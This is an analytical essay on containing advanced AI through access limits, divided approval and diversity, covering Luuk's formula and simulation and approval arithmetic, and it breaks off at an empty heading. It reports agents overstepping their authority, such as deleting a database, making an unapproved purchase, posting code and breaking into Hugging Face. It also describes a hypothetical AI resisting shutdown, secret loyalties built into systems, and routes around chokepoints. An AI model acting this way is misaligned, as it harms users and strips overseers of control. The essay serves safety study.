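# Containing advanced AI by limiting access, dividing control and preserving diversity

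## What limiting access, dividing control and preserving diversity mean

Architectural containment is an approach to AI safety that designs the systems around an AI to limit what it can do, whatever its goals are. Its advocates leave the AI model as it is and decide which computers it can reach, who must agree before a dangerous action goes ahead, and what keeps running when the model fails. Most of the approach consists of limiting access, dividing control and preserving diversity. Rival proposals would concentrate advanced AI in a few hands, halt its development, or prepare society to withstand failures whatever their cause.

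### What an agent can change

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions through software tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing settings. This ability to act is the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent as a combination of a language model, tools, credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open other systems) and an objective.

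*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) expresses much the same idea with the formula A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the software runs, and P the agent's authority and privileges. According to the paper, danger arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the agent can use the excess through its tools, particularly when text from an untrusted source influences the model.

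An agent can get far more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that when a user logs an agent in with one standard kind of access token for code repositories (shared stores of program code), it gains roughly 40 tools that work on all the repositories the user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. The agent gets all of this access even if the user only wants one spelling mistake corrected.

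*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes an AI system's permissions from its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities its environment offers. For example, an agent that can reach a social media site to read posts may lack permission to publish there, and permission to publish has no effect if the agent cannot reach the site. Permissions and affordances depend on the agent's surroundings, whereas its capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in practice) are properties of the model.

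Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can execute with its present permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations, and argues that control matters more than intelligence. However well a system reasons, it cannot affect the outside world without a channel to it, while an unintelligent system with authority over critical machinery can do enormous damage. Luuk compares the latter to rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state. These extreme cases are hard to dispute, but cases in between are less clear because a capable system may find ways to widen its own permissions. Luuk counts that as a gain in control, which is consistent with the definition but leaves intelligence with a bigger role than the ranking suggests.

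An agent's answers can also have effects, but only when someone acts on them. If an engineer follows every recommendation without checking it, the agent effectively has that engineer's permissions.

### The three measures in one control room

Suppose a regional grid operator, the company that balances electricity supply and demand across a region, wants an AI agent to forecast demand and suggest how to route power. Switching orders open and close the circuit breakers on high-voltage lines, and a wrong order can black out a city. The machines that carry out these orders are part of the company's operational technology, the computers that run physical systems such as power grids, water plants and factories.

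An access limit is a rule or technical barrier that keeps an AI system from reading or changing a given system. Here the operator gives the agent read-only access to meter readings and weather reports, but no credentials for the breakers. The most drastic access limit is an air gap, which means that the protected system has no network connection to outside networks. Least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the permissions its task needs, is far more common.

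*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five layers of least privilege, all of which apply on the grid. The operator must decide whether the agent can see a switching tool at all, whether its current step requires the weather service, which substations it may ask about, how much of each answer it receives (customers' names can be removed, for instance), and whether any second agent it starts gets narrower access than the first.

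Division of control, which some writers call fragmentation of control, means that no person, institution or AI system can take a critical action alone. In the example, every switching order needs approval from two organisations, say the operator and the company that owns the lines. Their joint approval works only if it is a chokepoint, a step that every route to a critical action must pass. If a maintenance laptop can still send commands straight to a substation, the approval is not a chokepoint. Many firms already keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The two-organisation rule is stricter because an error or a deception has to get past two sets of staff with different employers.

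Diversity means using AI systems, suppliers and fallbacks that are different enough that one flaw does not disable or corrupt them all. The grid operator keeps a second forecasting system from another supplier, as well as staff who can run the network by hand. The opposite is monoculture, wide dependence on one system or supplier, so that one flaw affects many users. Monoculture makes common-cause failure more likely, meaning that several components fail at once because of one shared flaw or event. If both forecasting products run on the same underlying model, a flaw in that model could make both fail. When AI systems check one another, there is also a risk of collusion, in which they cooperate against the purposes of the people who set up the checks.

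The measures have to be used together because permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the agent may write its forecast to a shared file, and an older program reads that file and issues switching orders automatically. Together, these permissions let a "read-only" agent move breakers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that this is why least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software, because reviewing permissions one by one misses the risk in the whole chain, and an agent's reach includes whatever it can get other agents to do. Two-party approval would catch the shared-file route if the rule also covers the older program's orders.

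### Goals, capability and surroundings

AI alignment means trying to shape a system's goals, so that an agent working on a power grid, for example, would have no tendency to cause a blackout even if it could. Limiting capability means using or building a less able system. Containment means treating the agent's goals and abilities as unknown and denying it control of the grid's circuit breakers.

Limiting access is a practical place to start because a company can decide what to connect to an AI system without first settling which abilities are dangerous. *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what threshold they become dangerous. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot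 misuse a credential that nobody issued, however sophisticated its reasoning, so the protection should last as agents improve. This is true of that credential but gives less assurance about the system as a whole, because an agent might find another exposed credential or persuade a person to issue one, a danger that *The Loss of Control Playbook* also raises.

Luuk also argues against relying on limits to intelligence. If AI improves itself very fast, no operator can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, so containment has to be in place beforehand. If the improvement is slow enough for people to intervene, limits on access also have time to work. And a less intelligent system with good instructions and broad access can still do harm. All the approaches can still be used together, and a sensible grid operator would want a well-behaved agent behind the barrier.

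Containment is meant to guard against AI systems that pursue their own goals, misuse by people, and malfunctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (including both unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Containment can do little about jobs, but it is attractive for the other risks because the operator need not know which one it faces. An agent without access to circuit breakers cannot open one, whether training left it with an unintended goal, a criminal hid instructions in a weather bulletin, or it misread a decimal point.

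Malfunctions of this sort have already happened on a small scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought the cheapest option after being told only to find it. The playbook classes both as "deviations", too minor and too easy to contain to count as loss of control. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before buying anything, but the training failed in this case. Operator could not have made the purchase without the means to pay.

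A serious failure also doesn't require a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. For example, people in a region without electricity have lost much of it, whatever caused the outage.

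### Two lines of descent

Computer security supplied most of the vocabulary. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once and whose builders put unusual effort into security. Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from that work in 1974. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), had eight:

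- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough to inspect.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on secret keys and never on a secret design.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give every program and user the smallest set of privileges that the job requires.
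- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Limiting access comes from the principle of least privilege, which the two engineers recommended mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Dividing control comes from separation of privilege. They credited that idea to Roger Needham and illustrated it with bank safe-deposit boxes and with nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. When different people or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. No principle on the list corresponds directly to preserving diversity. Least common mechanism is the closest, because a flaw in a shared mechanism can affect everyone who depends on it.

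Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles only as warnings, a way to make flaws fewer and less serious. Nobody then knew how to build a system without flaws, and tests of many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to access information without authorization.

For decades organisations applied least privilege loosely, by job role, because no one could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can set permissions for each one, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes from its tests that this is feasible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* is more cautious, because developers are tempted to give agents a broad set of tools at the start to keep them flexible, and because a task's wording can be ambiguous or a manipulated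 prompt can request too many permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the principle itself one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on agents, citing guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, but notes that it is not yet enforceable regulation.

The other line begins with speculation about machines that did not exist. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes a 1965 article in which the early AI researcher I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

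The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that proviso in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which divides the possible safeguards into motivation selection, which shapes an AI's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Boxing, a form of capability control, lets the system affect the outside world only through a few restricted channels. Physical boxing takes away robot arms and other manipulators, and might add a metal mesh to block improvised radio signals. Informational boxing bars the system from communications networks and restricts its messages to human gatekeepers, in the extreme to yes or no. Stunting limits the system's intellectual abilities through slow hardware, little memory or restricted information. If the stunting is too light, the AI may work out how to make itself smarter, but too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software. Bostrom thought physical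 confinement was worth having as a supplement to other precautions, but warned that it might create a false sense of security.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds the objection that boxing and stunting only gain time, because someone less careful will eventually build an unconfined AI that overtakes the confined one. It also says this may be too pessimistic, since people might get useful work out of a confined system in the meantime.

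Much of the current thinking on containment focuses on protecting the systems an AI could damage rather than confining the AI itself. The confinement Bostrom describes encloses one machine and fails completely once that machine gets out. A power grid operator cannot confine a model that thousands of other companies already use, but it can keep that model, and any model from a careless new developer, away from the grid's breakers. This approach requires every hospital, bank and waterworks to build and maintain its own defences.

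### Where the positions part

The oldest dispute is over whether barriers hold. Pessimists such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that institutional safeguards can withstand a superintelligence. One version of the argument is that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk concedes that if this is true, containment is futile and alignment is the only safeguard left. But to bypass the barriers quickly, a superintelligence would have to locate the flaw, get the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. How hard each step is depends on the system. Luuk also concedes that limits on access may come too late in purely digital settings, such as machine-speed financial transfers, because no physical gate slows them.

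Dividing control and preserving diversity also depend on separate systems being independent. If both organisations in the grid example consult the same AI model before they sign, one error can pass both checks. Contact between systems weakens independence too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats any communication path between two agents as running in both directions, because even an agent that only takes orders can influence the agent giving them through the work it sends back.

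Even a well-designed limit can weaken in use. People who must approve many requests stop reading them, and users tend to grant more access than a program needs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists both as well-known problems of permission systems. Luuk expects commercial pressure for agents with broad powers, and for fewer approval steps because they cause delay. Whether limits survive this pressure depends more on organisations than on software.

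*The Loss of Control Playbook* accepts that restricting a system's permissions makes it less useful, and expects the incentive to relax those restrictions to grow as AI becomes more capable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes judging any least-privilege scheme by its wrongful refusals, its delays and its burden on users, as well as by the attacks it stops. When a storm brings down a power line, for example, the grid agent might identify the right switching order in a second and then wait several minutes while two organisations confer. The fault can spread in that time, so the operator has to weigh the delay against the chance that the order is wrong.

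## The case for limiting what AI systems can reach

Luuk published the fullest recent case for access limits in November 2026. It includes a formula for an AI system's impact on the world, a list of conditions for a sudden catastrophe, and a simulation in which more and less intelligent systems search for new capabilities. The formula proves less than it seems to, and one of the simulation's main results follows mostly from arithmetic. A practical argument for barriers still holds despite both problems, but it is weaker than Luuk's.

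### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk writes a system's competence, meaning its power to bring about large effects, as the sum

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control. Each is a score from 0 to 1 for a given field, goal and period of time. Intelligence has a narrow meaning here. If two systems have the same knowledge and the same computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose hypotheses more often pass a test. Knowledge means the relevant facts that a system can read with the permissions it starts with. If it hacks into an archive to learn more, Luuk counts the break-in as a gain in control.

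The term IKC covers discovery, in which a system works out something new and can act on it. KC covers following a known recipe, which takes little intelligence. C alone covers raw authority, as when a crude program with no understanding of rivers can open a dam's floodgates.

Suppose a system has I = 0.9, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1. Its score is 0.045 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.195. Raising its intelligence to the maximum of 1 would increase the score only to 0.2. Raising its control to 0.5 instead would increase the score to 0.975, five times the starting value.

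Rearranging the formula makes this example less impressive. Every term contains C, so the sum equals C × (1 + K + IK), and five times the control must give five times the score. The part in brackets ranges from 1 to 3, so a system with perfect knowledge and intelligence has at most three times the impact of one with the same access but no knowledge or intelligence. Luuk has no measurements to support that ceiling. In an appendix, Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law, and grants that other expressions could replace the discovery term. If discovery counted a hundred times as heavily (100IKC + KC + C), the same system would score 4.65. Halving its intelligence would then cut the score to 2.4, and halving its control would cut it to about 2.3, so neither measure would have a clear advantage.

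When C is zero, the whole sum is zero whatever the weights, which is a good reason to deny access wherever a system can do its job without it. Most useful agents need some access, though, and for them the formula does not show how to divide effort between restricting access and restricting intelligence.

Access seems to have mattered more than intelligence in a small outage at Amazon in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported, according to the technology news site The Decoder, that Amazon's cloud business treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers could also make changes without a second person's approval. Amazon denies that AI was at fault. It blames misconfigured access controls and says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption, which affected one service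 in one of its 39 regions. In both accounts, somebody had too much access. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use, and this protects equally well against mistakes by engineers and by AI tools.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk's main target is the fear of a "fast takeoff", in which a superintelligence gains decisive power within minutes, days or a couple of weeks. Luuk breaks the scenario into six conditions:

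1. Someone builds a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent either has the knowledge it needs for a catastrophe already or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control of something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it competent to carry the catastrophe out.
6. It uses that competence destructively, and soon.

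Limiting what an AI agent can read makes it harder for the agent to start with the knowledge or acquire it quickly (conditions 2 and 3). For example, a developer can leave dangerous details out of the training data, and a laboratory can split its secrets among separate archives so that one break-in doesn't yield a complete recipe. Limiting what the agent can change slows the step from knowledge to control (condition 4). Luuk wants that step to require independent confirmation by other people at several gates, so that it takes months instead of days. Alignment addresses the final condition, which Luuk leaves aside by assuming that the agent would misuse its power.

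Luuk argues that gaining new knowledge of the physical world also takes time because it requires experiments. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, long records of planetary observations and the experiments that prompted the theory. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A superintelligence designing a new pathogen or material would also have to make it, measure it and often wait for results.

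Critics can reply that automated laboratories would run thousands of experiments at once. Luuk answers that this would not shorten any of the experiments, and that the agent would need money, equipment and permissions to run such laboratories, all of which count as control. Critics can also reply that people already know enough to cause a catastrophe, so the agent only has to combine that knowledge. Luuk accepts that this may be true and says it makes access limits more important. I think he is right, but the defence then depends on a single step.

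If a machine that can cause a catastrophe already exists and only a login screen protects it, missing knowledge and slow experiments won't delay an AI agent, and preventing the catastrophe depends entirely on that screen.

The six conditions also describe only a fast, deliberate route to catastrophe. Luuk notes that catastrophes can happen by accident or over a longer period. An agent that collected permissions over two years, each properly approved, would never trigger a defence meant to slow a sudden escalation.

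### How much faster a better searcher is

To estimate what intelligence adds, Luuk treats discovery as a search through a pool of hypotheses. Some of them are productive, meaning that testing them yields a gain, and the rest waste time. At each step a searcher with intelligence b has a probability b of picking the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the pool is productive, its chance of a productive pick is b + (1 − b)r. Dividing one searcher's chance by another's gives the speed advantage:

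M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

M is how many times faster the more intelligent searcher finds its next productive hypothesis, b1 is that searcher's intelligence, b2 is the other searcher's intelligence, and r is the fraction of hypotheses in the pool that are productive. If b1 = 0.9, b2 = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the more intelligent searcher has a 0.91 chance of picking a productive hypothesis on each try and the other has a 0.19 chance, so M is about 4.8.

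If every hypothesis is productive, r is 1 and the advantage disappears, because even random picks succeed. As productive hypotheses become rarer, r approaches zero and M approaches b1/b2, which is 9 in this example. Luuk concludes that the ratio of the two intelligence levels caps the speed advantage, however hard the problem is.

The model implies a cap, but the figure of 9 depends on assumed values. Luuk assigned 0.1 to a "regular" searcher and 0.9 to a superintelligent one. If a good human researcher should be rated 0.01 instead, the cap is 90, and nobody knows how to measure the right value.

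The model also gives every searcher the same time per test. Luuk calls this the model's strongest structural assumption, because a superintelligence might invent an instrument that makes later tests much faster, or an assay that checks many hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that the agent would also have to spend time testing the new method, but concedes that the simulation leaves out the resulting gains.

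### What the chokepoints do in the simulation

The simulation gives each searcher 100 real hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. In most scenarios Luuk adds useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. The simulation measures how long the searcher takes to make every gain available to it. It covers six scenarios and five intelligence levels, which range from choosing hypotheses almost at random to choosing them perfectly, with 100 runs of each combination, or 3,000 in all.

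A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. In two scenarios, Luuk also places chokepoints on the ten hypotheses that unlock the most others. A simulated wait for authorisation makes each of these take 20 times as long to test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one.

| Scenario | Regular searcher's mean time | Superintelligent searcher's mean time | Speed advantage |
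|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The first two rows illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding useless hypotheses raises the superintelligent searcher's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the regular searcher wastes more time. The superintelligent searcher's own time hardly changes. A large advantage therefore requires a problem with many useless hypotheses, and in the physical world such problems usually need slow experiments. Someone who predicts a fast takeoff through new physical technology has to explain how those experiments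 could be finished so quickly.

In the digital setting, chokepoints cut the superintelligent searcher's advantage over the regular one from 8.6 to 2.8, and its advantage over an almost random searcher from 77.2 to 18.0. Luuk takes this as evidence that chokepoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, but adding the same fixed delay to both searchers would also shrink the ratio between them. Suppose one team needs 86 days for a project and another needs 10. If both must also wait 32 days for a permit, they take 118 and 42 days, and the ratio falls from 8.6 to 2.8 even though both were delayed equally.

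In Luuk's results, the digital chokepoints added about 41 units to the superintelligent searcher's time and about 56 to the regular searcher's. Even with chokepoints, the superintelligent searcher finished sooner than the regular searcher did without them.

Absolute time is a better measure for a defender. The chokepoints lengthened the superintelligent searcher's task from 10.5 units to 51.5. That delay could be enough if the people responsible for a system need 30 units to notice an intrusion and respond, but not if they need 60. This argument for chokepoints holds even if they affect intelligent agents no more than others.

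The simulated gates are less restrictive than real ones in that they always open eventually, whereas a human approver can refuse. But they are more restrictive in other ways, since searchers can't forge an approval or find a way round, and they sit idle while they wait, when a real agent could do other work. Luuk says that the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems, and that it omits competitive races, discovery by reasoning alone, and the reuse of earlier results in new combinations.

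Another result in the table is awkward for the paper, whose title ranks control above limits on intelligence. Replacing the superintelligent searcher with a regular one in the unprotected digital setting lengthens the task from 10.5 units to 90.3, a bigger delay than the chokepoints cause. Luuk chose the length of the authorisation waits, and longer ones would reverse that comparison, but the simulation gives no reason to prefer either measure. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence causes substantial delays in every scenario.

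The preference for access limits therefore depends on practical arguments, mainly that nobody could reduce a fast-improving system's intelligence in time. Luuk also cites Bostrom's objections to stunting, but one of these is that a limited system is less useful, which applies to access limits too.

### Digital systems, and agents that gain access

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital settings. Software can test thousands of ideas while a chemist waits for one result, so an agent may acquire missing knowledge quickly. If what it wants to control is also digital, it may not need to take any physical step. Luuk's examples are machine-speed financial transfers and cloud servers that anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure. Access limits cannot stop an agent that gets past them before anyone responds and acts as soon as it has control.

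Luuk proposes to "put physics in the loop" by making critical digital actions depend on something outside the software, such as a physical key or the agreement of several people. Luuk's exception excludes digital systems that already have slow tests, independent approvals or active defences. The proposal would rebuild the rest so that they are no longer purely digital. This is coherent, but it means the argument offers the least protection to the systems that AI agents can operate most easily.

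A harder problem is that the formula treats control as fixed, when a capable system might gain more. In the worked example, raising I from 0.9 to 1 added almost nothing to the score of 0.195. But suppose the more intelligent system can also persuade an engineer to issue it another credential, raising its control from 0.1 to 0.2. The score then about doubles, to 0.4.

Luuk recognises this route but argues that persuasion matters only if it leads to authority over something critical. An agent that deceives one employee gains little if a second person must approve the action through a separate channel. This is a reasonable answer for a well-designed organisation if the software cannot bypass the people, but some pessimists think a superintelligence would always find a way to do so. Confidence in existing barriers has already fallen. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for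 sharing AI models, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay contained.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, also favours limits on access but expects them to help less over time. It says they can reduce the danger now and in the near future, but predicts that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a disaster once something sets it off. An ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, even if researchers had solved alignment. Luuk, by contrast, presents control as the main way to reduce the danger at any level of capability.

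The team's forecast depends partly on people handing over access because it is useful, and there is evidence that they are doing so. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents. Some tools only read or analyse information, while "action" tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool, but a change that large is hard to dismiss. Agents were gaining control through ordinary product decisions, without having to trick anyone.

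### The recommendations in practice

Luuk asks policymakers to require audits of everything an AI system with access to infrastructure could do with its tools and permissions (its "action surface"). For critical actions, Luuk also wants separation of duties, so that whoever proposes an action cannot approve it, and hardware-backed approval, in which a physical device has to confirm the decision. Infrastructure operators should add delays and staged approvals to critical digital actions. AI developers should keep their models in an advisory mode by default, and make any power to act subject to explicit approvals, rate limits and logging.

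An audit has to consider the setting as well as the permissions. Bengio and colleagues list the importance of the surrounding systems, along with access and permissions, among the deployment features that affect the risk of losing control. The Apollo Research team adds that risks can vary widely within the same institution. If an army uses AI both to transliterate archive documents and in a targeting system, a malfunction in the first use is much less dangerous than one in the second.

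*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) sets out one way to do such an audit. The researchers start with a multiple-choice test of the work an AI system would do, and treat each wrong answer as an action it might take by mistake. They list the access and permissions each mistake would require, then look for any they can remove. In their example, the system can reach unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. Removing two permissions prevents it from classifying information too highly and from leaking secrets to someone without clearance. The method is practical, but it covers only the mistakes the test's writers thought of.

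General-purpose tools make audits harder. An auditor can list everything that a tool for reading one calendar might do, but not everything an agent might do with a web browser. Stein found that general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the growth in action tools.

Advisory mode is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, describes a user who wanted only recommendations and found that the agent had started rewriting the document. The study counted 52 cases of agents stepping outside their role in this way and 498 of agents doing more than the task called for. These reports cannot show how often agents misbehave, because satisfied users have little reason to post.

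Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, and ran four AI models on them in several configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The forbidden action was technically possible in each task, and only the user's instructions ruled it out. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account.

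Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Telling the models to reason harder made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Ordinary pressures caused more violations than malicious instructions (23.5% compared with 17.6%). Because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, the rate in everyday use is probably lower than 19.2%.

These results support Luuk's emphasis on technical limits, since more reasoning did not make up for a missing barrier. A read-only forum account would have prevented the post whatever the agent concluded about its instructions. The results also support letting agents consult the user. Agents that did so before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not, though this may simply be because more cautious agents were more likely to ask.

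### The 2023 advice on shutdown

Three years before Luuk's paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside advised companies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) to keep AI out of the riskiest settings until it was conclusively shown to be safe. They opposed using AI in settings where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as critical infrastructure. They also thought AI systems should refuse open-ended assignments in the outside world, such as making as much money as possible.

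One argument for limiting access describes a hypothetical AI system that behaves well until so many people use it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. This dependence gives the system power before it has broken into anything. It then begins to pursue goals of its own and secures some of its hardware against being switched off. By the time anyone realises, stopping it is difficult or impossible.

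Luuk's audits could miss this danger, because they count the actions a system can take but don't measure the harm of losing it. A grid operator's forecasting agent might have no access to the circuit breakers but be the only forecaster left after the experienced staff have gone. It would pass an audit of its permissions, but the operator could no longer switch it off safely. To follow the 2023 advice, the operator would have to keep people or another system ready to take over the forecasts, and practise the handover.

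## The case for dividing authority over AI among institutions

The security of an access limit depends on the people who can lift it. Advocates of dividing control therefore want different people in different institutions to hold the powers to build, test, deploy and stop an advanced AI system. A deceived official, a disloyal insider or an agency that has come to serve the industry it regulates could then do little alone.

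### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Anyone who wants to take over a country has always needed many soldiers to obey orders and many officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They worry about heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

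They describe three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader and ignore the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, which might pass it on to later systems it helps create. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, design weapons or break into computers far better than anyone who might oppose them.

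Many of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose divide control. They say developers should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups and let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person to direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want the legislature and the executive each to build the expertise to oversee leading AI projects, and they advise against a single centralised project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers. Another of their proposals, that AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, is a matter of alignment.

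All this is a forecast. Nobody has yet staged a coup in the way the report describes, and armies still depend on people who can refuse an order. But that check could weaken long before AI replaces every soldier, because a coup that needs 500 loyal officers is easier to organize than one that needs 5,000.

### Where to draw the lines

The easiest way to divide control is to require several approvals within one organisation. Amazon did this when it introduced peer review for access to its production systems. A second reviewer can catch a mistake or stop a rogue engineer. However, both reviewers work for the same chief executive, who can dismiss either of them for refusing, so internal approvals do little to constrain the company leaders Davidson and colleagues worry about.

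Several separate institutions are harder for one person to control than a single one. When authority is divided, a developer builds the model, an independent evaluator tests it for dangerous abilities, an operator such as a hospital decides what it can reach, and a regulator can punish or stop any of them.

Governments can also divide the enforcement of AI rules. A draft law that two members of the US House of Representatives published in June 2026 would have let state attorneys general enforce federal AI rules alongside the federal Attorney General. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that with several enforcers, the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". This protects against a federal enforcer who fails to act, but not against a weak rule, because all the enforcers would apply the same one.

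Competition policy works by keeping any one firm from dominating the market. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Van Beek (2025) asks US competition authorities to require advance notice of acquisitions and investments involving AI companies, and to scrutinise agreements between AI developers and the largest technology firms. Such deals can escape notice. A government study found that five large technology companies had not reported 94 deals above the usual size threshold, although exemptions may have covered some of them.

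Van Beek says that unchecked consolidation makes people more likely to lose power to an out-of-control AI, but offers little support for the link. Davidson and colleagues argue more convincingly that a dominant firm's leaders might have capabilities that nobody else could match. But competition doesn't give anyone the power to block a rival's release. If five rival firms can each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Competition therefore guards against domination by one firm, but makes it more important that somebody outside the firms can stop a release.

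### The arithmetic of approvals

Suppose a power company must approve every switching order that an AI agent proposes. Each approver has a 10% chance of being deceived by a bad order and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a good order arrives. The approvers fail independently.

If two approvers must both agree, a bad order passes only when it deceives both, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But a good order passes only when both are available, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the rule blocks 19% of good orders.

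With a third approver and a rule that any two signatures are enough, a bad order passes only if at least two approvers are deceived. Exactly two can be deceived in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and all three are deceived with probability 0.001, for a total of 2.8%. The rule blocks a good order only if at least two approvers are unavailable, which also has a probability of 2.8%.

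| Approvals required | Bad orders approved | Good orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring unanimous approval from more people improves security but causes delay. Having spare approvers can help with both. For example, requiring approval from any three of five people can be more secure and cause less delay than requiring it from both of two. But a larger group means paying more salaries, and more people with inside knowledge who could be bribed or deceived.

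Having more approvers than required signatures also prevents any one approver from vetoing an action. If there are two approvers and both must sign, a captured agency can block a good action, for example to protect a favoured company from a competitor, even though it can't approve a bad one alone. If any two of three approvers are enough, the other two can outvote it.

These figures are for one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. At 2.8%, that takes only 25 attempts. A company that records refusals but takes no further action therefore loses much of the benefit of dividing authority. The figures also assume that the approvers' errors are independent. If both approvers rely on the same AI model, the 1% rises towards 10%.

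### Judges and the judged

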